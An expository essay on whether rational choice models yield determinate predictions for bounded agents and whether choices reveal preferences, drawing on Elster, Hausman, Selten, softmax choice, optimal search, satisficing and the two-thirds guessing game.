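# Whether rational choice models can predict bounded agents, and whether behaviour reveals preferences

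## What a determinate prediction is, and what inferring a preference requires

In a rational choice model, an agent takes the option that best satisfies its preferences, given its beliefs. Economists use such models to predict what shoppers, voters or investors will do. They also use them in reverse, to infer people's preferences from their actions. Both uses can fail when agents are bounded, meaning they have limited time, information, attention or computing ability. The model may not predict a single action, or it may predict one that people do not take. And an observer who sees only the action may be unable to tell whether a preference, a false belief or a mental limit produced it.

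In *When Rationality Fails*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2012) treats rational choice theory as primarily a theory of how people should act, and only secondarily an explanation of how they do act. The theory predicts that people will do what it recommends, so wherever its recommendations are ambiguous, its predictions are too.

### The parts of the model

The model needs a set of options, the agent's beliefs about those options, the agent's preferences among outcomes, and a rule connecting them, which is that the agent takes the best option it believes it can have. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a shopper called Jill who prefers bread to bananas and bananas to apples. The shop has run out of bread, so Jill buys a banana.

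"Best" here means best as the agent sees it. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, imagines a man who wants to kill his neighbour and believes that the way to do it is to stick a pin through a puppet. Given that belief, sticking in the pin is rational. Elster's full account of rationality also requires that the man's beliefs fit his evidence as well as possible, which this one hardly does, and that he has put the right amount of effort into gathering evidence.

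An agent's preferences must have some order for there to be a best option. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. People can easily break transitivity by accident. Elster gives the example of someone who prefers one apple to another whenever it is better on two of three criteria: price, taste and how well it keeps. Apple A can beat B on price and taste, B can beat C on price and keeping, and C can beat A on taste and keeping. Then no apple is best, and a trader could in principle charge this person a small fee for each swap from A to C, C to B and B back to A, leaving them with the original apple and less money.

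When preferences are complete and transitive over a finite set of options, numbers can represent them. Hausman suggests listing the options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line, then numbering the lines in any way that gives higher lines higher numbers. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, record only the ranking, so numbering three options 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as numbering them 900, 2, 1. Saying that Jill "maximises utility" means only that she chooses the highest-ranked option she believes she can get. It does not imply that utility is something pleasant that she accumulates.

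Ordinal numbers are no use once outcomes are uncertain. Take a farmer, again Elster's, who must choose between two crops. The traditional variety is equally likely to give a good harvest (utility 3) or a mediocre one (utility 2). The modern variety is equally likely to give an excellent harvest (5) or a poor one (1). Expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

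- traditional: ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5
- modern: ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3

The farmer should plant the modern crop. But if the numbers were only ordinal, we could replace 5 with 3.5, since the four harvests would stay in the same order. The modern crop would then score 2.25, and the recommendation would flip.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by asking about lotteries. We can set the utility of an excellent harvest at 5 and that of a poor one at 1. If the farmer is indifferent between a good harvest for certain and an even chance of an excellent or a poor one, then a good harvest is worth 3, halfway up the scale. If a mediocre harvest is as attractive as a one-in-four chance of an excellent harvest and a three-in-four chance of a poor one, it is worth 2. Utilities measured this way are cardinal, which means that comparisons between differences are meaningful even though the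 zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The procedure works only if preferences over lotteries obey some further axioms, and people's actual choices often violate them. The utilities already reflect the farmer's caution, because they come from how the farmer compared the lotteries. Marking down the modern crop again because a poor harvest would be a disaster would count that caution twice.

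### Predicting too little and predicting wrongly

The economist Robert Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, defines a theory of choice as determinate if a complete description of a person's desires and beliefs always yields a unique course of action, except where the person is indifferent. Economists usually want their theory to have this property, and Elster thinks it is what attracts most practitioners to the theory. Under suitable mathematical conditions, a utility function has a single highest point, and the theory predicts that the person will choose the action at that point.

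A buyer has looked at five cars. Two of them, A and B, are clearly better than the other three, but the buyer cannot say which of the two is better. Elster suggests testing whether the buyer is indifferent between them by offering a five-cent discount on A. An indifferent buyer would then choose A, but this buyer probably still could not decide. The buyer's preferences are incomplete, so rational choice theory cannot predict whether the buyer will choose A or B.

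Elster calls the theory's failure to yield a unique prediction "indeterminacy". It can arise from preferences, as with this buyer, but also from beliefs or from the question of how much evidence to collect. In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, Elster points out that incomplete preferences are not irrational; they just reduce the theory's power to predict.

The theory still excludes three of the five cars, so although it is indeterminate, it is in Elster's phrase "weak, but not useless". If the buyer takes B, the theory's prediction is true but weak, and something else, such as habit, the salesman or a coin toss, must explain why the buyer chose B over A. If the buyer takes one of the three worse cars, despite knowing everything the theory assumed the buyer knew, the theory is wrong. Elster calls this inadequacy and regards it as more serious than indeterminacy, which calls for a supplement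 to the theory. An inadequate theory needs to be repaired or replaced.

*Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, by the economist Reinhard Selten, gives one way to judge whether a prediction is too weak. It applies to theories that predict only that the outcome will fall in some subset of the possible outcomes. A theory's score is its hit rate, the share of its predictions that come true, minus its area, the relative size of the predicted subset. Suppose that 90% of buyers in the position just described choose A or B. The theory allowed two of the five cars, an area of 0.4, so it scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A theory that allowed all five cars would never be wrong, but it would score 1 − 1 = 0.

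A prediction can also give a probability for each action. This is useful because people do not always repeat their choices. Tomasz Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* cites growing evidence that when people face the same economic choice again, whether minutes or days later, a substantial fraction reverse it. When someone does, a model that names the same action both times must be wrong at least once. A model that gives action A a probability of 70% may be right about the whole run of choices, and its prediction is still determinate because the data can contradict the 70% figure. A prediction of "A or B" with no probabilities is not determinate in this sense.

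### From behaviour back to preferences

So far the reasoning has run forward, from beliefs, preferences and limits to behaviour. The reverse problem starts with the behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to do without subjective preferences altogether and to build the theory of the consumer on observable choices. A preference that an observer attributes to an agent on the basis of choices is a revealed preference. Not every set of choices will reveal one. Here are two people, each offered three drinks two at a time:

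| On offer | Anna takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| tea or coffee | tea | tea |
| coffee or juice | coffee | coffee |
| tea or juice | tea | juice |

Anna's choices fit one ranking: tea, coffee, juice. Ben's fit none, because they go in a circle. Under the usual consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who takes x when y is also on offer never takes y alone from any other set containing both. Ben has not broken this rule yet, since he has faced each pair only once. But if he chooses from all three drinks together, he will break it whichever he takes. If he takes tea, for example, he passes over juice, which he earlier chose over tea. Hausman sets out the theorem that if a person's choices from every set of options satisfy the axiom, then there is a complete and transitive ranking in which the person always takes the highest-ranked option available.

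The test is weaker than it looks. If a person chooses once from each pair of three drinks, the choices can turn out in eight ways, and six of them fit some ranking. A person who tossed a coin for each choice would therefore pass 75% of the time. By Selten's measure, the theory would score only 0.25 even if everybody in a group passed.

Passing also shows less than Samuelson hoped, and Hausman's counterexample is Romeo. Romeo would rather elope with Juliet than die, but he takes poison because he falsely believes she is dead. Eloping was in fact among his options, so if preference is simply choice, he preferred death to eloping. Economists could reply by defining preference in a technical sense that doesn't refer to Romeo's mental states, but Hausman answers that they don't stick to any such definition. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons, which Hillary Clinton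 had proposed to close, rose sharply. To explain this, an economist has to mention what investors believed as well as their preference for higher returns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers side with Hausman and take preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choice. Revealed preference still has recent defenders, at least for empirical economics.

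Even calling Ben inconsistent requires an assumption about which differences between options count. He may regard juice instead of tea as a different option from juice instead of coffee. If we describe the options that finely, his choices no longer form a circle, and nobody else's would either. The observer has to decide how finely to describe the options, and can't determine that from three rows of choices.

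### What it means for a preference to be identified

In econometrics, a quantity is identified if ideal, unlimited data would fix it uniquely under the stated assumptions. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) describes this, roughly, as whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Two values are observationally equivalent if the same data could have come from either. When the data rule out some values but leave several possible, the quantity is partially identified. Collecting more of the same data will not solve this problem, which is separate from having a small sample.

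Suppose that Anna always takes the drink she likes best and knows what is in each cup. If we see her choose between every pair of tea, coffee and juice, her choices identify her ranking. They do not identify her utilities, since any numbers in the same order would fit her choices equally well. If she is never offered coffee against juice, her ranking is only partially identified. We can learn that tea comes first, but watching her pick tea more often won't tell us how she ranks the other two. And if we stop assuming that she knows what is in the cups, a choice of tea could mean that she prefers tea, or that she prefers coffee and mistook the tea for it. In Hausman's summary, choice data can identify beliefs or preferences only with assumptions about the other.

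An observer can infer more from choices between lotteries, but still can't separate a person's attitude to risk from how much the person values each extra unit of a good. Many separating parents would rather share custody equally than take an even chance of full custody or none. Elster notes that such a parent may value each extra hour with the child less than the last and not mind risk as such, or may value each extra hour more than the last but dread losing the child altogether. The two parents can have exactly the same cardinal utilities, so their choices can't show which explanation is right, though intuition may favour one in a given case.

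Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment, because someone has to assume how the data were produced. For preferences, the crucial assumption is the behavioural model, which is the observer's account of how preferences produce behaviour. One such model is that a person always chooses the option she most prefers, which a single mistaken choice would refute.

### The softmax rule

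The most common way to allow for slips is the softmax rule. It gives each option *a* in a set *A* the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

where *u* is the option's utility and β, a number that is zero or greater, says how sharply the agent responds to differences in utility. Take two options with utilities 1 and 0, and set β to 1. The better option then has probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%. With β at 3 it rises to about 95%. At zero the agent picks at random, and as β grows without limit the rule turns into the ordinary one of always taking the best.

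*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists three independent precedents for the formula: work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, work by the economist Daniel McFadden in 1974, and the Boltzmann distribution in physics. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates Luce's assumptions that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If a third option with utility 0 is added to the example, the best option's share falls from 73% to about 58%, but it remains *e* times as likely as either of the others. The second assumption is not always believable. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Softmax then gives each option a probability of one third. A traveller who does not care about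 colour would presumably still drive half the time, in which case softmax's prediction would be definite but wrong.

Surprisingly, mistakes help an observer infer preferences under this rule. If an agent always takes the best option, the observer learns only how the agent ranks the options. But if the agent takes the better option 73% of the time in one pair and 95% in another, the observer can also infer that the second difference in utility is about three times the first, provided that β is the same in both. The frequencies identify only β multiplied by the difference in utility, so a strong preference in a careless person and a weak preference in a careful one can both produce 73%. More observations won't distinguish the two cases unless the observer fixes the scale in some other way.

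The rule has spread beyond psychology and economics to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act by pursuing rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes the rule as the default model of variable choice in that field and notes that it also underlies methods for learning rewards from human behaviour and feedback.

### Bounded agents

People's actual mistakes need not follow the softmax rule or any other simple rule. People seldom have a ready-made ranking of all their options, and Hausman follows the economist Herbert Simon in saying that it may be rational for them to use strategies that save mental effort and allow for what they do not know and cannot work out. Such strategies will sometimes lead them to choose an option that they later find worse than another they could have had. Predicting someone's behaviour therefore requires knowing their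 strategy as well as their beliefs and preferences. For anyone trying to infer a preference from behaviour, the strategy is a third unknown, in addition to the two in the case of Romeo.

Four cases test whether a rational choice model yields a determinate prediction for bounded agents, and whether that prediction is right. They are picking berries, guessing games, billiards and tennis, and choices between gambles, and they include the best-known defence of the model, that it may treat people as if they calculated so long as it predicts well. Five cases test the reverse inference, from behaviour to preferences. Three of these, a bet on a wife's recovery, knitters choosing dresses and a manager replacing bus engines, show how much an observer must assume about beliefs, mistakes and foresight before choices identify a preference. The other two concern AI systems that learn preferences from people.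 They test what happens when many preferences fit even complete knowledge of behaviour, and when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

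## Picking berries: how much information a rational agent should gather

Someone goes into an unfamiliar wood to pick berries. Berries grow in clusters, so the first bush she finds is probably not the best one around, and it makes sense to look further before filling the basket. But she can't pick while she is looking, and it will get dark, so she has to decide how long to look. Elster uses this example to show that rational choice theory can fail to determine a single action even when the agent is alone, wants something simple and is trying hard to be rational.

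The theory does rule some things out. Settling for the first bush would be a mistake unless it is a rich one, because a short walk takes little time and could turn up something much better. Looking until nightfall would also be a mistake, since she would go home with an empty basket. Between these extremes, Elster argues, there may be a wide interval in which no stopping time is irrational and nothing favours one over another. Another ten minutes of looking is worthwhile if the improvement she can expect outweighs the berries she could have picked in that time. She can estimate the berries, but the improvement depends on what the rest of the wood contains, and she can't learn that without doing the very search she is deciding whether to make.

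Planning a war can involve the same difficulty. Before Germany invaded France in 1940, its leaders could learn about the French army's equipment and organisation by spying. In Elster's view, they could learn about its fighting spirit only by fighting it, so they had to decide whether to invade before they had that information.

One response is to have the theory predict only that people will not do anything irrational. Elster considers this but expects most practitioners, who want unique predictions, to refuse. Their refusal would be reasonable. If the interval between the bounds takes up 70% of the afternoon, predicting that the picker will stop inside it can score at most 0.3 on Selten's measure, even if every picker does.

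### Tests whose costs are known

Elster contrasts the wood with a medical decision. Doctors can screen for bowel cancer by testing stool samples for hidden blood, and they can repeat the test to catch cancers it missed. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, works through figures from a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki. Out of 10,000 people, 72 have cancer. Each test detects 11 out of 12 remaining cancers, so the first finds 66, the second finds 5.5 of the remaining 6, and the third finds about 0.46. The third round costs $22,527, or $49,150 for each extra case. The sixth round is cheaper, at $12,494, but finds so few cases that Elster puts the cost per case at $47,107,214.

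The number of tests worth doing also depends on the value of finding a cancer. Elster cites a calculation that men in dangerous jobs such as coal mining wanted about $200 more a year to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed, which puts the value of a life at about $200,000. If every cancer found is a life saved, as Neuhauser and Lewicki assumed, then the third test is worth doing and the fourth, at $469,534 per case, is not. Any value of a life between the third and fourth tests' costs per case would also justify exactly three tests.

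At the time, the American Cancer Society was recommending six tests. Baker shows that six could seem cheap because the average cost per cancer found is only $2,441. The average is that low because the first test finds nearly all the cancers. The society lowered its recommendation after the article appeared. So the theory's advice was good in this case, but anyone who had used it in 1974 to predict the society's recommendation would have been wrong.

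These costs are uncertain too. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results*, a simulation study of bowel cancer screening, cites estimates of the tests' sensitivity from 26% to 80%, all below the 92% that Neuhauser and Lewicki used. At 80% sensitivity and the same cost per round, the fifth test costs about $163,000 per case and the sixth about $680,000, so someone who values a life at $200,000 should do five tests instead of three. Repeat tests also may not be independent, because some cancers may never bleed. The same study describes 184 cancer patients who were tested on three consecutive days. Given the first day's results, about 6 of them should have tested negative all three times if the tests were independent, but 17 did. In *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*, Brown and Burrows (1990) rejected the most famous figure altogether.

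But researchers can settle a dispute like this by testing more patients. The disease and the test stay much the same from one patient to the next, so results from the first thousand help with the rest. Elster makes an exception for such cases in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, where he says that an agent can usually work out how much information to collect only when the choice is highly stereotyped and repetitive. This exception may not cover the berry picker, who might visit this wood only once.

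### A search problem with an exact answer

Economists who study search can say exactly when the picker should stop, provided that she knows enough about the wood. Suppose that the quality of a patch is a number from 0 to 1, that every quality is equally likely, and that each look at a new patch costs *c* in the same units. Looks are independent of each other and she can take as many as she likes. If the best patch so far has quality *z*, another look helps only if it turns up some *x* greater than *z*, and the gain is then *x* − *z*. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

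$$\int_z^1 (x-z)\,dx = \frac{(1-z)^2}{2}$$

She should keep looking as long as this is greater than *c*, and stop at the first patch whose quality is at least

$$z^* = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

If *c* is 0.02, she should stop at the first patch with a quality of at least 0.8. One patch in five is that good, so she will need five looks on average, at a total cost of 0.1. Her chosen patch will have an average quality of 0.9, which leaves her 0.8 after costs. No other rule does better on average, and the optimal threshold is a single number rather than an interval.

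Now suppose she thinks the range runs from 0 to 1.5, with everything else unchanged. The expected gain from another look becomes (1.5 − *z*)²/3, and the stopping point rises to 1.5 − √(3*c*), or about 1.26. If the best patch in the wood is actually 1, she will walk past patches of 0.9 and 0.95, and she won't stop at any patch unless she revises her belief. This policy is optimal given what she believes. An observer therefore needs to know her beliefs to predict when she will stop, and can justify calling her irrational only by showing that she should have believed something else.

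She ought to revise her belief, but how many disappointing patches it should take to change her mind depends on how likely she thought each range was at the start. A patch below 1 is one and a half times as likely if the range ends at 1 as it is if the range ends at 1.5. If she first thinks the two ranges equally likely, then after five patches below 1 she should give odds of about 7.6 to 1 on the smaller range. But if she starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the larger one, she needs six such patches before she should think the smaller range even slightly more likely.

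The picker's initial belief matters because she uses it to decide how much evidence to gather, and each piece takes time she could have spent picking. Enough evidence would outweigh the belief, which is why starting points are usually said not to matter for long, but by then she would already have done the looking that the belief was supposed to help her plan. Elster himself gives an example of evidence outweighing initial beliefs. Two people start out 60% and 30% sure that a prime minister is competent, and after three good years for the economy they are 97% and 89% sure. Unlike the picker, they get their evidence just by waiting.

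A picker who has never been in this wood has little on which to base her initial belief. She may remember other woods, but she has to decide which of them were similar enough to count. She could treat every upper limit as equally likely, but then she has to choose a maximum for the upper limit itself. Elster's account of rationality requires beliefs to fit the evidence as well as possible, but when there is hardly any evidence, many beliefs fit it equally well. The mathematics of search therefore answers Elster's argument only if the picker knows the wood well.

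### Preferences that do not settle the matter

The berry picker cannot tell how much evidence to collect. Elster adds that beliefs can also be indeterminate because people do not know the relevant facts or causes, especially when the consequences lie far in the future. They can also be indeterminate because each person's best action depends on what others will do, as in the guessing games of the next section. Even someone with settled beliefs may have no best action if her preferences are incomplete.

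The buyer who cannot choose between cars A and B, even with five cents off A, is in this position. But five cents is a tiny part of the price of a car, and an indifferent buyer might not notice it. Elster grants elsewhere in the same chapter that people can be indifferent between things because the difference is too small to notice. A larger discount avoids the problem. Suppose that the buyer takes B when A is $100 cheaper, and the next day takes A when B is $100 cheaper. If she likes saving money and her tastes did not change overnight, no complete and transitive ranking fits both choices. A discount of $5,000 would presumably settle the matter, so here, as in the wood, the theory gives an answer only at the extremes.

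Sometimes an agent's preferences are incomplete because he cannot compare effects on other people. If I want to give my only ice cream to whichever of two children would enjoy it more, I may have no way to tell which child that is. More often, according to Elster, people cannot rank their options because they cannot compare the likely outcomes. He quotes Samuel Johnson, who thought that anyone who deliberates carefully about how to live must in the end "conclude by chance". The buyer could try to learn more about the two cars, but like the berry picker, she doesn't know whether that is worth the trouble.

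A choice made by chance can also mislead anyone who later tries to infer preferences from it. Elster imagines a person torn between law school and forestry school who chooses law school more or less at random, then justifies the decision by deciding that income matters a great deal. She may make other choices on that basis. An observer would see her consistently choosing money and might conclude that she went to law school for the income, although choosing law school is what led her to value income so highly.

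### What Elster came to doubt

Elster did not start out as an opponent of the theory. Mongin (1991), writing about his earlier books, found in them less a social philosophy than a method, one that used rational choice theories to think about human affairs. By 2007 Elster had concluded that the theory explains less than he once thought. He asks whether real people act on the calculations that fill the mathematical appendices of leading journals, and answers that he does not think so. (The defence that people merely behave as if they had done the calculations comes up with the billiard players.)

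Indeterminacy can't be the whole reason for this change, because *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, from the late 1980s, already lists the sources of indeterminacy. The 2007 book deals at least as much with the many ways people act that the theory excludes. Elster still thinks that the theory, in a rough common-sense form, explains much everyday behaviour, and that game theory has clarified the structure of social life even where it predicts little. He also notes that people want to be rational, which brings their behaviour somewhat closer to the theory. He regards choice as more fundamental to explanation than constraints or selection.

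### Settling for good enough

The best-known alternative is Herbert Simon's. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed that people take the first satisfactory option they find instead of looking for the best one. They have an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Simon later called this satisficing. A satisficer needs to know only what she would settle for, so she can choose without calculus or beliefs about the rest of the wood.

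An observer needs to know it too, and Simon's rule does not supply it. In the wood where quality runs from 0 to 1 and each look costs 0.02, different aspiration levels give these results:

| Aspiration level | Looks, on average | Quality found, on average | Quality minus cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

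A satisficer who aspires to 0.8 behaves exactly like the optimal searcher. Someone who aspires to 0.6 and someone who aspires to 0.9 both do only about 6% worse, although the second looks four times as much as the first. Because the loss is so small, experience pushes people only weakly towards the optimal level. Results also vary a good deal from one trip to the next, so a searcher may never notice the loss.

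Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A picker who holds out for 1.26 would then lower her standard after enough disappointments and eventually stop. But to predict when she will stop, we now need to know where her standard started and how fast it falls. A picker who lowers her standard by 0.1 after every bad patch will stop much sooner than one who lowers it by 0.01.

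Satisficing can still be useful for prediction. Someone who had seen the picker take patches above 0.7 and leave those below it on several earlier trips could predict her next decision quite well. But the prediction would rest on her past behaviour, and would work just as well if her standard of 0.7 were foolish. Satisficing describes how a bounded agent might decide, but it doesn't restore what made rational choice theory attractive, the ability to predict what someone will do from her wants and beliefs alone.

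### Deciding how to decide

Another repair keeps the assumption that agents optimise, but has them take the downsides of deliberating into account. People can certainly deliberate too much. Elster calls it hyperrationality when they look for the decision that would be best if deliberating had no downsides, and his examples include tourists in the South of France who drive to Spain for cheap cigarettes without counting the cost of petrol. A court that investigates which parent is fitter to have custody may harm the child more than if it had tossed a coin. It seems that a rational agent should weigh the downsides of deliberating against the benefits, and stop when the downsides are greater.

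But how does she know the costs and benefits of further deliberation? Assessing them, Elster writes, "is itself a costly and uncertain operation". She could think about how much to think, but that takes thought too, and so on. In everyday life people do stop somewhere. The problem, Lin writes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, is to explain what would make it rational to stop.

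The economist Barton Lipman found a way to end the regress, at least for someone building a model. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines an agent who can have either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so in one sense she has all the information she needs, but she hasn't worked out whether it is prime. Lipman therefore lets her regard both "prime" and "not prime" as possible, even though one of them is logically impossible.

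Once she is uncertain, she has more than two options, because she can also try to find out. She could use a computer, or look for a shortcut. She may not know how long the computer would take, so she also has ways of finding out which method to use, such as buying a book of algorithms, and she may be unsure about the book. At each level her options create new uncertainty, and the uncertainty creates new options. If *U* stands for the uncertainty that comes with a set of options, and *D* for the options that an uncertainty gives rise to, the regress closes if there is some set of options *O* for which

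$$O = D(U(O))$$

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. In the set *O*, every way of resolving her uncertainty about her options is already one of her options.

Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever does not generally get there. A procedure might begin with a computation from level 1, continue with one from level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but an agent who has all the finite levels can use it. Lipman therefore takes all the finite levels together as a new starting point, adds the procedures that this makes possible, and repeats the construction as far as necessary, using the transfinite numbers with which mathematicians count beyond infinity.

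The construction eventually stops producing anything new because Lipman limits how many levels a single computation can draw on. The limit can be an enormous infinite number, but it has to exist. Without it, there would be a computation for every possible set of states, telling the agent whether the truth lay in that set. A set always has more subsets than members, so her options would outgrow any description of her uncertainty. Because the number of branches in a procedure is also limited, there is a level so high that no single procedure can reach all the way up to it. Every procedure available at that level has already appeared at a lower one, so the regress ends. The finite levels are enough for a more modest agent, whose computations each have finitely many possible results and draw on finitely many levels, and who can take only a capped number of steps.

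In Lipman's account, the modeller does this climbing, not the agent, to arrive at a complete list of the agent's options as she perceives them. Once the list is complete, he argues, we have to assume that she takes the option that seems best to her, because the only other explanation for her choice is whim. Her perceptions may still be badly wrong, so a modeller can consistently treat a person of limited rationality as someone who optimises, which many economists had doubted.

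The result gives an observer much less. It proves that a suitable set of options and perceptions exists without showing how to construct one, and Lipman says it provides no way to get from the objective facts of a situation to the agent's perception of it. Small changes in presentation could matter a lot. Someone choosing among 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second on the list is always better than the first, and avoid the first, but she may not if the better strategy is in row 20,000. Two berry pickers with the same tastes, in the same wood, could each be at a fixed point, with one walking on because the far side of the hill looks promising to her and the other picking because it doesn't. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that only one option will seem best. To get a unique prediction, an observer would have to measure the picker's perceptions first.

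### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists have tried to specify the time and effort that thinking takes precisely enough to make predictions. Lieder and Griffiths set out the approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher specifies a person's problem, the mental operations she could use to solve it, and the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then predicts that she will use the combination of operations that best balances accuracy against time and effort. This stops the regress because the researcher does the optimising and assumes that evolution or learning has brought the person close to the result.

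Suppose the picker estimates how good the wood might be by recalling other woods she has known. Each recollection costs *k* in effort, and after *n* of them the expected loss from her remaining ignorance is *a*/*n*. The total cost is

$$\frac{a}{n} + kn$$

which is lowest when *n* is √(*a*/*k*). With *a* at 0.36 and *k* at 0.01, she should recall six woods and then act. That is a determinate prediction, and it has testable consequences: if recalling a wood becomes four times as much effort, she should recall three. But the researcher must not choose *k* after seeing what she does. Whatever number of woods she recalls, setting *k* to *a*/*n*² makes that number optimal, and the theory can't fail.

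The best results come from experiments in which researchers control the problem and can observe how people think. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway and colleagues had people plan routes on which the rewards were hidden until clicked, so the clicks recorded what each person considered and in what order. The best way to plan depended on how the rewards were arranged, and people adapted their planning accordingly. The optimal model broadly described their behaviour, and did so better than any single rule of thumb. This is much more impressive than fitting one pattern of behaviour after the event, because a cost of planning chosen to fit one arrangement would not automatically fit the others. People also departed from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers thought might come from mental limits they had not yet identified.

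Defenders of the approach can also reply that researchers can measure the costs separately instead of guessing them. Westbrook, Kester and Braver did so in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013). They offered people a choice between a demanding memory task for more money and an easy one for less, and adjusted the amounts until the two were equally attractive. The difference in pay was the price people put on the extra effort, and it rose as the task got harder. A researcher could use a price measured in one task to predict behaviour in another, without adjusting the model to fit.

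That is a good answer to the objection that the theory can explain anything, but it has two weaknesses. First, the value of *k* is inferred from people's choices, so it is a revealed preference, and it is right only if the participants knew how hard each task would be and chose what they really preferred. Second, the prediction also needs *a*, which depends on how much woods differ from each other and how bad a wrong guess about this one would be. In a planning experiment, researchers set the rewards and can make sure that participants know them, but the berry picker has to supply *a* herself in a wood she has never visited.

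## Guessing games: choosing when the best action depends on others

The berry picker didn't know what was in the wood, but its contents didn't depend on her plans. When the result depends on what two people do, each has to predict what the other will do, while the other is doing the same. Bicchieri (2009), in *Rationality and Indeterminacy*, argues that even perfect reasoners may be unable to work out what to do in such cases, and that an observer who knows their preferences may be unable to predict their choices.

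### A sale at $1 or $2

In Bicchieri's example, a seller asks either $1 or $2 for something the buyer values at $3, and both know this. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and the buyer gets $3 minus the price. If the buyer refuses, neither gets anything.

A strategy is a complete plan, so the buyer's strategy has to cover both prices. She has four possible plans. In this table the seller's payoff comes first:

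| Seller asks | She accepts either price | She accepts only $1 | She accepts only $2 | She refuses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. If we leave out strategies that involve randomising, this game has three:

- He asks $2 and she accepts either price.
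- He asks $1 and she accepts only $1.
- He asks $2 and she accepts only $2.

In the equilibrium with a price of $1, for example, the seller would lose the sale if he asked for more, and the buyer can't do better than paying $1.

Suppose that both players are rational, that each knows the other is, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. It rules out her plan to refuse both prices, because accepting is better for her whatever he asks. It rules out nothing else, so all three equilibria remain possible.

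Common knowledge of rationality doesn't even guarantee that the players will reach an equilibrium. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce argued that it implies only that each player's strategy is rationalizable, meaning that it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, and that this belief credits the other player only with strategies that can be justified in the same way. If the buyer is certain that the seller will ask $1, then accepting only $1 is a best reply, since she doesn't expect to face a price of $2. If the seller expects her to accept either price, his best reply is to ask $2. If they play these strategies, she refuses his price and there is no sale, although both are rational and each could defend what they believed.

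An observer would see only the price and whether the buyer accepted it. Rationalizable strategies can produce all four combinations, so the prediction scores zero on Selten's measure.

Game theorists have tried to rule out the less reasonable equilibria by refining the definition of equilibrium. The simplest refinement is subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be optimal at every point in the game, including points that the players don't expect to reach. If the seller asks $2, the buyer gains $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so her threat to refuse is not credible and he should ignore it. She would lose even more by refusing a price of $1. The only equilibrium left is the one in which he asks $2 and she would accept either price.

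That is a unique prediction, but it needs more than rationality. Selten justified it by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. If there is a tiny chance that the seller will ask $2 by accident, a buyer who expects $1 does better by planning to accept either price. Bicchieri objects that an unexpected move could also be a signal. If the buyer and seller trade every day and she refuses $2 on Monday, she may have made a mistake, or she may be showing that she will hold out for $1. There is no general theory of how the seller should revise his beliefs, and Selten's refinement works only if both players interpret surprises in the same way and know that they do. The prediction also assumes that the payoffs in the table capture everything the players want, so it fails if paying $2 would annoy the buyer by more than a dollar's worth, because she should then refuse.

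### Two thirds of the average

Some games have only one equilibrium, so players don't have to choose between several. In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) shows that the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. If the highest number picked is above 0, two thirds of the average must be below it, so whoever picked it could improve their chances by going lower.

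Players could also reach 0 by elimination. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and players have no reason to pick anything higher. If everyone sees this, no one has a reason to go above 44.4, and if everyone sees that, the limit falls to 29.6. Getting below 1 takes twelve such steps, and reaching 0 takes infinitely many.

Nagel ran this game with 67 people in four sessions. Groups of 15 to 18 sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds. The winner of each round got 20 German marks (about $13). In the first round, nobody picked 0 and only 6% picked a number below 10. The average was 36.7, so the best choice was about 25, and anyone who played the equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

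The equilibrium prediction was therefore definite but wrong, though this doesn't show that the players were irrational. Picking 0 makes sense only for someone who expects nearly everyone else to pick a number close to 0, and a player who expected an average of 37 was right to pick 25. The 10% who picked numbers above 67 made the clearest mistake, because those numbers are never better than 66.7 and usually worse. Most of the others may have been rational and correctly doubted that everyone else would reason all the way to 0.

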